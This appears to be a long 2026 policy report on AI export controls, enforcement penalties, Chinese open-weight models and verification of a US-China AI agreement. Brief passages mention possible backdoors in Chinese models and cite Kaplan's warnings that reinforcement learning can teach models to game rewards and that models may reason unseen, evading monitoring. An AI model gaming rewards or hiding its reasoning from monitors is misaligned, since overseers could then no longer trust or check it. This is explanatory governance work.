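The order came into force just before a G7 summit in France. President Macron warned there that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would hurt American AI companies and their foreign customers, according to the National Law Review. The National (2026) reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, asked for continued access, and that diplomats discussed a group of "trusted partners" that would share advanced models. The French AI and Digital Council called the episode the arrival of a "kill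 switch" Europeans had long feared. Chris McGuire complained in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the order kept Canadians from using the models while loopholes still let chips go to China.

The order also undercut the administration's programme to promote exports of American AI. *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (Axios, 2026) cites an industry source who said foreign customers would now find it harder to commit to American products. Most of them have few alternatives, since nearly all leading models are American or Chinese, so a quick move away from American AI is unlikely. But Chinese open-weight models now have an obvious selling point.

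### Fast, but neither targeted nor accountable

Anthropic complied with the embargo within hours because it still controlled the servers. By comparison, BIS's remote-access rule gives data centres with existing Chinese customers 90 days to get a licence.

The order was badly targeted. Lutnick was worried about foreign military intelligence, yet by Anthropic's account the order led the company to withdraw a model available to hundreds of millions of people. An order limited to certain countries, and to companies with owners there, could have used checks that Anthropic already had. Those checks are imperfect, as the distillation campaigns show, but a nationality test that the company couldn't carry out was no better. The carve-out of 26 June was precise because it named the customers, which a government can do for a hundred institutions but not for the whole public.

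The government's action was weakest on accountability. It never published either letter in the Federal Register. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). A bipartisan group of House members had already asked why the government acted and whether other companies should expect the same treatment, Duncan (2026) reports. Officials can reasonably keep a flaw secret until it is fixed, since publishing it would help attackers. But they could have published the order's legal basis and the conditions for lifting it without describing the flaw.

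The case for imposing the embargo at all is also uncertain. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic is an interested party, but others can repeat the test fairly easily. If it is right, the embargo kept very little from foreign attackers. The embargo did change Anthropic's behaviour. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also refuses more requests that are harmless. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary process, so other developers will probably treat the June executive order as less voluntary than its wording suggests.

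It is also unclear whether Commerce had the power to issue this order. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that a user of an online model gets access to its abilities but does not receive its weights. BIS had itself advised cloud providers that renting out computing power exported nothing to the user. Commerce lifted the order before any court ruled on the question.

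### The control on model weights

Commerce already had a written rule on model weights in June, but it wasn't enforcing it. Entry 4E091 of the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule covered the weights of advanced closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, about thirty times as many as DeepSeek-V3's main training run. Exporters needed a licence to send such weights to any other country, and by default BIS would deny licences for countries outside a short list of allies. The rule also covered weights that a foreign company had trained abroad using American chips.

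BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the text remained in the regulations. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in May 2026 that the announcement was itself a rule and that BIS should have submitted it to Congress. The remote-access rule removed entry 4E091 and the provision on foreign-trained weights in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight.

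The control on model weights would have mattered most if an American developer wanted to store its best model in a foreign data centre. It would have done little about foreign customers who use a model on American servers, or about thieves, who would ignore the licence requirement. Removing it leaves BIS without a standing control on the weights themselves, though BIS can still restrict particular users and uses, or send a company another letter.

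### Why nobody can recall published weights

The weights control never covered open weights, because export law generally excludes published technology. Such a control would also be hard to enforce, because anyone who downloads the files can copy, change and run them without contacting the developer. People have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times, according to the National Law Review. The developer can stop publishing updates and a website can remove the files, but neither affects existing copies.

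After a developer publishes a large model's weights, a government can still restrict the chips needed to run the model, regulate companies that host it for others, or forbid its own contractors to use it. Publication also helps investigators slightly, since they can search the weights for traces of the hardware used to train the model.

### Chinese open weights in American companies

The National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models processed about 61% of the text on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. That figure excludes companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it probably overstates the Chinese share of all use. The Chinese model Qwen is also the base for roughly 40% of new adapted models on Hugging Face. Some American products depend on Chinese models less visibly. Cursor, a coding tool, drew criticism in March 2026 for building its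 Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi 2.5.

On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees called US companies' use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) lists Airbnb and DoorDash among their examples. The chairs want to bar Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open models instead. They warn that companies would need years to remove the Chinese models later.

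The risk depends a good deal on how a company uses the model. A company that runs the weights on its own servers need not send data to China, but one that uses a Chinese company's app sends its questions to that company. Officials also fear backdoors. Semafor notes that nobody has produced solid evidence of one, but this is only mildly reassuring because a well-made backdoor would be hard to find. That is a fair reason to keep untested models out of a power grid, though it applies less to a shopping app.

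A contracting ban would also need a definition of a Chinese model. A contractor can easily avoid running Kimi itself, but may not know that a supplier adapted its model from Kimi or trained it on Kimi's outputs. If Anthropic's allegations are correct, some of Kimi's capabilities came from an American model. A workable ban would require suppliers to disclose the base model and any models used to generate training data, although nobody could fully check the training-data disclosure.

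### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), deploying a restricted model overseas would count as an export, but letting foreigners use it through a website, app or programming interface would not. Technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and open-source exports of restricted technology would get a simpler licensing process. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese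 AI* (2026).

Suppose a developer in each country has a powerful new model:

| What the developer does | United States, December 2026 | China, under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the weights | Generally no licence | Simplified licensing if the technology is on the list |
| Installs the closed model in a foreign data centre | No standing control on weights, but BIS can require a licence by letter | Licence if the model is restricted |
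| Serves foreigners through an interface | No standing control, but Commerce required a licence by letter in June | Not covered |

The Chinese draft regulates the movement of technology, which is what export controls were designed for. It lets Chinese companies keep selling access abroad, and Beijing loses little control by allowing this because it still has authority over models on Chinese servers. The American order restricted access itself, because American developers' best models are closed and foreigners mostly use them online. Beijing also published a draft list for companies to comment on, whereas Washington restricted one company by private letter. Companies can plan around the Chinese approach more easily, although it is still unknown how officials will grant licences.

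For foreign users, the most important part of the draft may be its treatment of new open releases. The draft exempts models that have already been released, since China can't take them back. But even a simplified licensing process would give Beijing a regular opportunity to block new ones. If it did, an American company that relies on Kimi or Qwen could keep its current version, but that version would gradually fall behind. If China's leading developers start to publish only their older models and sell access to the newest through interfaces, that would suggest either that the controls are affecting releases or that the companies have found they earn more that way.

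## Penalising violations

American penalties for breaking export controls fall mostly on suppliers and middlemen, because BIS can reach them more easily than it can reach a foreign developer. The table lists the penalties roughly in order of severity.

| Penalty | Who usually feels it | What the government needs |
|---|---|---|
| Warning letter | Supplier | A belief that a violation may have occurred |
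| Fine | Supplier, or a middleman with assets | Evidence of a violation, though usually not of intent |
| Denial of export privileges | Supplier or middleman | An imminent or ongoing violation, or a criminal conviction |
| Entity List designation | Middleman or developer | Reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a significant risk |
| Prosecution | Individuals, and sometimes their companies | Proof beyond reasonable doubt of a wilful violation |
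| Measures against a country | Most buyers there | BIS's own judgement about the risk of diversion |

A warning letter closes a minor case without a fine, but BIS can hold it against a company that breaks the rules again.

The maximum fine is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to *Penalties* by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The government normally raises the fixed amount each year for inflation, but it did not in 2026 because a government shutdown had prevented officials from publishing the October 2025 price data needed for the calculation, as Baker McKenzie explains. This makes no difference to most server orders, because twice the value is larger for any transaction above about $187,000. BIS can fine a company that broke the rules unknowingly, but Lawfare reports that the agency is reluctant to do so without evidence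 of "knowledge".

A denial order bars a company from taking any part in transactions under the EAR and bars others from exporting with it. For a manufacturer that depends on exports, this is usually worse than a fine. BIS can issue a temporary order for up to 180 days without hearing the company first. After certain criminal convictions, it can deny export privileges for up to ten years.

BIS and the other departments involved can put a company on the Entity List without showing that it broke any rule. They can therefore list a developer that never signed an export document. They add companies by majority vote but remove them only by unanimous vote (Federal Register, 2024), so one department can keep a company on the list.

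Prosecutors can seek up to 20 years in prison and $1 million in fines per violation. According to *Four DOJ Cases Trace Nvidia Chip Smuggling to China* (Dennis, 2026), they have charged eleven people in four cases since November 2025. People can't escape a prison sentence by dissolving a company, but they can be imprisoned only if they are in the United States or in a country that will extradite them.

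Measures against a whole country are the bluntest of these penalties. The November licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries affect honest buyers there as well as smugglers. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for choosing these five. Without that evidence, a government that wants the requirement lifted can't easily tell what it has to fix. Eastland reports that under the current text of the MATCH Act, American officials would negotiate with allies before imposing chipmaking-equipment controls on those allies' companies.

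### When a fine outweighs the gain

Suppose a company can make $20 million by illegally selling a $100 million shipment of servers. The maximum fine is $200 million. If the company keeps its profit and cares only about money, the fine deters it when

p × $200 million > $20 million

where p is the chance of a fine. The chance has to exceed 10%.

It is unclear whether the real chance is that high. Epoch AI's central assumption was that about a quarter of chip smuggling has been exposed. If half of the exposed shipments led to the maximum fine, the chance would be 12.5%, which is just enough. If only a fifth did, it would be 5%, and the expected fine would be half the profit. BIS also settles most cases for less than the maximum, according to Mondaq's *Export enforcement update huge penalty imposed for semiconductor re-exports to China*. If it settled for half, the chance of a fine would have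 to exceed 20%.

The calculation also assumes that BIS can collect the money. A shell company can pay its profits to its owners and dissolve before BIS opens a case.

| Amount BIS can collect | Chance of a fine needed to deter the sale |
|---|---|
| $200 million | Above 10% |
| $100 million | Above 20% |
| $40 million | Above 50% |
| $20 million or less | No chance is high enough |

Dennis reports that the US attorney in the Texas smuggling case said the company involved, Hao Global, had "virtually no assets or resources". The chips were worth $160 million, so a fine of twice their value would have been $320 million, which the company could not have paid.

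David Peters, who heads enforcement at BIS, told Congress that current fines are too low to deter violators (Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). A bill in the U.S. Congress would raise the maximum to $1.2 million or four times the transaction's value. In the example, a 5% chance of a fine would then be enough to deter a solvent company, but the higher maximum would not make the shell any easier to deter. Another bill would give the government ten years instead of five to bring a case (Office of Rep. Ryan Mackenzie (2026), *Mackenzie, Castro Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement*). That would help with violations that surface late, though a shell would have even more time to disappear. Both bills passed committee by 44 votes to 0 in April (House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026), *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary*).

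Seizing the chips works better against a shell company than fining it. In the example, the middleman has paid $80 million for servers it expects to sell for $100 million. If agents seize one shipment in five, and the customer pays only on delivery, the middleman's average loss from seizures (0.2 × $80 million) equals its average profit from the other shipments (0.8 × $20 million). Its backers lose the money even if the company has no other assets. If the customer paid in advance, the developer may bear the loss, which rarely happens with a fine. But agents have to find the servers before they reach China.

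### How much BIS can check

BIS's enforcement unit had 299 positions in July 2026, including 25 officers stationed abroad (Kessler, *FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). A year earlier, it had 12 officers abroad (Axios, *BIS head defends budget hike request*, 2025). One officer covered all of South-East Asia and Australia, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge*, which probably predates the increase.

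These officers carry out many of BIS's end-use checks, in which officials visit a foreign buyer to see whether it has the goods and is using them as promised. BIS made roughly 1,000 to 1,500 checks a year in the early 2020s. They covered every kind of controlled product in dozens of countries, so most data centres with American chips were unlikely to be visited in a given year.

The $450 million requested for BIS in fiscal 2027 is nearly twice the $235 million Congress provided for 2026, according to Torres Trade Law. Kessler said the request would increase the enforcement unit to 669 positions, with 65 officers abroad. It is hard to judge whether that is enough because GAO, the congressional audit office, found in 2025 that BIS had no long-term staffing plan.

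Peters argues that enforcement pays for itself. His unit received $87 million in fiscal 2025, and its cases produced about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. These figures are a fair argument for the budget but a poor measure of deterrence, because an agency that deterred every violation would collect nothing, and one that pursued only companies able to pay would look very productive.

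### Settlements in 2025 and 2026

BIS's total penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Kessler. By July 2026 it had already imposed twice as much in administrative penalties as in all of 2025. The largest recent settlements were with established suppliers:

| Company | Penalty | What BIS penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | $252.5 million | Chipmaking equipment sent to a company on the Entity List |
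| Cadence Design Systems | $95 million | Chip-design software exported to listed companies |
| Bosch | $36 million | Electronics and car software diverted to a listed company |

None of these companies is an AI developer or a chip smuggler. Because a few cases account for so much of the total, the increase doesn't show that a typical violator is now more likely to be punished.

The Applied Materials fine was the legal maximum, twice the value of the sales, but it came to about 1% of the company's annual revenue. Mondaq reports that the settlement also requires audits and includes a suspended denial order. If Applied Materials breaks the terms, BIS can activate the order and stop its exports. That threat probably does more to change the company's conduct than the fine.

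### The Megaspeed listing

On 23 November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, its first additions since October 2025. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* identifies five of the six as Megaspeed's parent and its subsidiaries in Malaysia and Thailand. The sixth, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba and had a financial arrangement with one of the Malaysian subsidiaries. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

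The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* reports that BIS cited a "significant risk" that the seven companies were or would become involved in diversion. BIS didn't have to prove that any of them had diverted chips, so it could act while the criminal investigation continued. The listing still came about two years after that investigation began and 17 months after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The listing restricts future supplies but doesn't recover chips that Megaspeed already has.

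Chris McGuire argues that BIS's listing of Megaspeed has essentially no effect on the company's access to Nvidia chips. BIS left out the Footnote 4 designation, which extends a listing to more foreign-made goods, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. On that reading, licences to supply Megaspeed with advanced chips would presumptively be denied, and the gap covers only less powerful chips. Tom's Hardware has the better argument on advanced chips, but BIS could remove the doubt by adding the designation.

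Politics also affects which companies get listed. To avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, the administration held off listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*. A developer that expects such protection has less reason to fear detection.

### Paying whistleblowers

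An employee may know about a violation long before BIS does. Lawfare notes that TSMC's production of chips for Huawei came to light only after TechInsights, a research firm, examined a Huawei processor. By then millions of chips had reached China.

The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would pay informants 10–30% of any fine that BIS collects because of their information. Foreigners would qualify, and informants could report anonymously at first. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026 (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026), and a House committee approved a similar one in April. But Eastland reports that three other chip bills will be added to the defence bill, so the Senate's bill may lapse in January.

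In the $100 million example, an award would be between $20 million and $60 million if BIS collected the maximum fine. An employee who reported the sale could therefore receive at least as much as the company made from it. If awards raised the chance of a fine from 8% to 12%, the expected fine would rise from $16 million to $24 million and exceed the profit.

The bill copies a whistleblower programme run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. IAPS's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act* credits that programme with helping to generate over $6 billion in penalties in a decade. Investigators might have found some of those cases anyway, so the total overstates what the awards achieved. *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) offers better evidence by comparing companies newly exposed to the SEC's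 awards with companies that similar state laws already covered. It estimates that the awards reduced accounting fraud by 12–22%.

The effect on chip smuggling could be smaller. The Senate bill bases awards on money actually collected, and smugglers may be less able to pay than the companies the SEC mostly deals with. An informant who exposes a shell company with $100,000 left could receive at most $30,000, and may live in a country where American law offers no protection. Congress could increase awards by also basing them on the value of seized chips. The bill also excludes many compliance staff and auditors, who are often the first to notice a problem, unless they have reported it internally and waited 120 days, or meet another exception. Smugglers could move a shipment during that wait.

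### Penalties for a broken promise

A developer that breaks a voluntary commitment faces none of these penalties. In the United States, however, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a developer whose public promise deceives consumers. Otherwise, governments and customers can publicise the breach, withhold contracts or exclude the developer from meetings.

Publicising a violation hurts the violator most when other companies have a reason to act on the information. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets non-binding standards against money laundering, publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated that a listing reduced a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. Dealing with a listed country brings banks and investors extra risk and paperwork. A list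 of AI developers that had failed to report could have a similar effect if chip sellers and cloud providers treated listed developers as high-risk customers.

A government can also write a voluntary commitment into its purchasing contracts, which makes it enforceable against the companies that sign. This has little effect on a developer that sells only to its own government. Excluding such a developer from summits and standards bodies affects it even less and removes one of the few settings in which outsiders can question its staff.

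Listing a supplier is more likely to affect an opaque developer than listing the developer itself. The Megaspeed listing, for example, could limit what Megaspeed's customers can rent even if BIS never learns their names. Listing the developer has less effect if it already buys through companies with no visible connection to it.

### China's laws against complying with foreign sanctions

China can penalise those suppliers for cutting off a Chinese customer. Its 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law forbids organisations from carrying out, or helping to carry out, discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese companies, and lets the injured company sue in a Chinese court. The law doesn't make clear which export controls count as discriminatory. In May 2025 the commerce ministry warned that anyone who helped enforce American restrictions on Huawei's Ascend chips might be violating the law.

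A Singaporean supplier with a factory in China may therefore risk an American fine if it delivers and a Chinese lawsuit if it refuses. Suppose refusing the $100 million order would cost it $30 million in China, plus the $20 million in lost profit. A $200 million American fine would then deter the sale only if the chance of being fined exceeded 25%. For a supplier with no business in China, the threshold would still be 10%, so American officials should expect the most resistance from companies with large Chinese operations.

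China has also penalised TechInsights, a company that helps detect violations. In October 2025 China put the company on its "unreliable entity list" and barred organisations in China from doing business with it or giving it sensitive information. Other research firms with staff or customers in China have a reason to be cautious about publishing similar findings.

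## Verifying an agreement between rival states

China punishes companies that help enforce American export controls because it never accepted those controls. If the two countries agreed on common limits, each would have a reason to let the other check its compliance, since it would want the same access in return. They have no such agreement yet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts one, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs and track chips to verify that members comply.

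If both states agreed, inspectors could enter data centres that officers from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rarely see. But each state would have to prove its compliance without revealing its models, data or algorithms, and each would worry that the other had an undeclared data centre.

### Four ways to cheat

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four ways a state could break such an agreement. It could lie about what its declared chips did, report truthfully and hope nobody noticed that the work broke the rules, do extra, unreported work on declared chips, or use chips at a hidden site. The paper covers only work that keeps thousands of advanced chips busy for months, because checking anything smaller would intrude on a much larger amount of ordinary computing.

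A state that cheats carefully will choose the violation least likely to be detected. If inspectors would detect 90% of violations at declared sites but only 30% of hidden data centres, the agreement's effective detection rate is about 30%. Better checks at declared sites would add almost nothing, but a second, independent method that finds 40% of hidden data centres would raise the rate to 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 58%.

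### Checking a declaration without learning secrets

Suppose a developer declares that it used a cluster to train one permitted model. Baker and colleagues describe methods that inspectors could combine to test this:

1. The developer saves copies of the model at regular points during training, along with the code and data.
2. The inspectors choose a few of the intervals between copies at random.
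3. A small "trusted cluster" repeats the training for those intervals and compares each result with the next saved copy.
4. Sensors at the data centre record how much power the chips drew, and the inspectors compare this with what the declared training should have needed.

The inspecting state supplies and guards the trusted cluster's chips, so it can believe the results. The developer's state controls what leaves the building and releases little more than a pass or fail. Repeating the intervals tests whether the declaration is true, and the power readings test whether the chips also did undeclared work.

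Neither test is ready, because a developer might be able to fake its training records and researchers can't yet predict a workload's power use precisely enough. Even a small error matters at the scale of a country. Suppose a state declares one million H100s and inspectors can account for 95% of their work. The other 5% is the work of 50,000 chips, which could perform about 1.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at 40% of their peak rate. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A state could therefore train a leading model within the margin of error.

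### What each layer can detect

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, power and other physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts more weight on chip inventories and inspections. The table combines the two sources, with interviews and whistleblowers in one row.

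| Layer | What it can detect | Readiness | Cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared chip inventory | Chips missing from declared sites | Manual counts could start now, but older chips are hard to trace | Each state opens its production, sales and ownership records |
| On-chip reporting or limits | What a chip ran, or an attempt to exceed a cap | Needs years of research and probably new chips | Both states accept the chips' design and software |
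| Network taps | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | Needs research, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Devices inside each data centre |
| Power and other sensors | Large undeclared use at a known site | Simple sensors exist, but the analysis is unfinished | Sensors on site and a trusted cluster |
| Inspections | Missing chips, tampering and hidden rooms | Ready now | Physical access |
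| National intelligence | Hidden sites and attempts to defeat the other layers | In use now, with uncertain results | None |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Could start quickly, with uncertain results | The state lets its citizens speak to inspectors |

Scher and Thiergart would track chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Developers can increasingly spread one training run over many small sites, which are hard to find, while the chips come from a narrow supply chain. They also think more physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet.

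On-chip methods would show most clearly what a chip did, but they have the worst security problem, because each state would have to trust hardware that its rival may have designed, made or tampered with. Fixing a flaw could also mean replacing the chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate devices are easier to secure, because both states can examine the design and add the devices to existing machines.

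Another option is to limit how chips communicate. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow connections to anything outside it. Such a group can still answer users' questions in text, but it can't efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the cables and equipment but none of the developer's code.

Whistleblowers are most useful when a violation needs many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94%. With 30 people it would be 26%, and a state would choose those 30 for their loyalty. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence, so that they can recognise false ones. They also suggest having inspectors meet employees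 regularly in person, so that the state can't easily silence them. Whistleblowers will become less useful as AI takes over more of the work.

### How ready the hardware is

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates how ready each is. Some appear at more than one readiness level because a simple version exists before a secure one. The table gives examples.

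| Readiness | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, trade data | Physical inspection | Export controls, closing cloud accounts |
| Near-term | KYC, chip registries, location software | Proof of a chip's software, using commercial security features | Controls on the wider chipmaking supply chain |
| Requires research | Counters of operations on the chip | Proof of training, secure processors attached to chips | Off-switches, remote disabling |
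| Speculative | – | Training runs that need several states' cryptographic approval | Networking limits built into chips |

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are also the least mature, which is true of four of the six he considers core to verification. The other two are physical inspection, which could start now, and supply-chain controls, which governments already use in part. An early agreement would therefore have to rely mainly on inspectors visiting data centres and factories.

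The ratings are Ansari's reading of published research, and secret work may be further ahead. He cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread. Work started in 2026 would finish between about 2031 and 2034. Ansari expects governments to lose their leverage over chipmaking between 2032 and 2036, as production spreads to more countries and training needs fewer concentrated chips. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about one type of secure processor, which they think engineers could design and test in under two years and then add to existing chips.

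Ansari also argues that these devices do not have to be unbreakable, as long as tampering leaves marks that inspectors can later find. A state could open up a few chips in a laboratory, but opening thousands would be impractical. A flaw that a state inserts at the factory is more dangerous because it can affect every chip in a production run.

### The lesson of Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors learned that they had missed a secret nuclear programme in Iraq, both at undeclared sites and at Tuwaitha, a research centre they had been visiting. Some of the work to enrich uranium had taken place at Tuwaitha in buildings they had not entered. A defector and intelligence agencies helped them find the equipment. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which requires states that accept it to report more of their nuclear industry and give inspectors wider access.

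As with nuclear material, an accurate count of declared chips would not reveal undeclared work at a known site. Part of Iraq's nuclear programme relied on an enrichment method from the 1940s that most countries had abandoned, so suppliers weren't watching for it. A state could similarly avoid a registry of Nvidia's chips by using older or domestically made ones. An agreement would therefore have to include factory monitoring, intelligence and whistleblowers from the start.

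Chips are in some ways harder to check than uranium. Enriching uranium leaves traces that inspectors can collect on a cloth, while a chip leaves none. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb hardly changes, but developers need less computing power each year to build a model of the same ability, so a hidden cluster that is harmless today may be dangerous in three years. A state could also copy a finished model to another site in hours. It helps inspectors that few factories make advanced chips and that a large data centre is hard to build without contractors who might reveal it.

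### The pacing proposals of 2026

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress. The institute recommends using the existing US-China dialogue on AI to draft guidelines and prepare verification measures.

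The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes a proposal that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made in September. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

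On 30 November Amodei added five principles for American legislation. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), they include mandatory risk assessments and tests, evaluators inside companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a more capable model helps build its successors. The government could also block training or use if a model's safeguards did not keep up with its abilities. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

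OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a numerical limit in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*, he wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they have reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of text it has not seen. Its logarithm, also called the loss, is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 means it typically gave the right token a probability of e^−0.99, or about 37%. A later model with a loss of about 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of about 47%, began to solve long-standing problems in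 mathematics.

### Kaplan's objections to perplexity

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that loss in pretraining, the first stage of training, is not enough to limit risk. Developers can make a model much more capable afterwards through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards, without changing that loss. IT之家 gives his comparison of OpenAI's models, using a capability index that Anthropic adapted from Epoch AI's:

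| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan adds that developers could easily game the measure. He also says that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores. He would combine capability tests, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors working on site, and a delay before internal use.

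Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against using loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed other measurements too. Kaplan also concedes that models with better pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down, which supports OpenAI's worry about monitoring. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a researcher at the evaluation group METR argues that perplexity is still a better basis for limits than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently.

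### Checking a developer that doesn't cooperate

The July letter asks a government to act, so it contains no promise that a developer could break. Amodei's waiting period would be almost impossible to check from outside, because a developer can start using a model internally without anyone else noticing. Evaluators inside the company could detect this, but only if the company or its government let them in. An American law could compel American companies to admit evaluators, but not a developer in China.

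Perplexity is a little easier to check when a developer publishes a model's weights, since anyone can then run the model on a chosen text. This test can show that the developer has passed the limit, but it can't rule that out, because the developer may have a better model that it hasn't released. Reinforcement learning also changes a model's predictions, so outsiders would need the version from before that stage.

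With a closed model, outsiders depend on the developer to run the test. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that scores are hard to compare because OpenAI uses its own company code as the test text and developers divide text into tokens differently. Measuring loss per character would reduce the tokenization problem. But if OpenAI published its test text, others could train on it and improve their scores without improving their models.

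Two cooperating states could partly verify an agreement by testing a model on a computing cluster they both trust. One would supply the model and the other a secret text, and only the model's score on the text would leave the cluster. Inspectors would still have to establish that the developer had no better model elsewhere, including on undeclared chips. If a developer refused both testing and inspection, the other state could rely only on intelligence, informants and rough estimates of the developer's computing power.

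### Whether export controls help or hinder an agreement

Avellar and Grunewald argue that enforcing export controls lets governments test methods that a broader agreement would later need. Scher and Thiergart add that controls concentrate computing power in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to join an agreement.

The first argument is right about chip registries, random sampling and inspections. It is weaker on the harder task of showing what the chips were used for, which BIS seldom attempts. Some of the tools are also useful to only one side. A location check that depends on an American company's keys may satisfy the US government, but the Chinese government would have little reason to trust it as evidence about American data centres.

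However, export controls make talk of mutual restraint look like an attempt to keep China behind. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's September plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development". If strict controls also speed up China's own chip industry, as in a game-theoretic model that Ansari cites, the chips it makes would not appear in American sales records and would be harder to verify.

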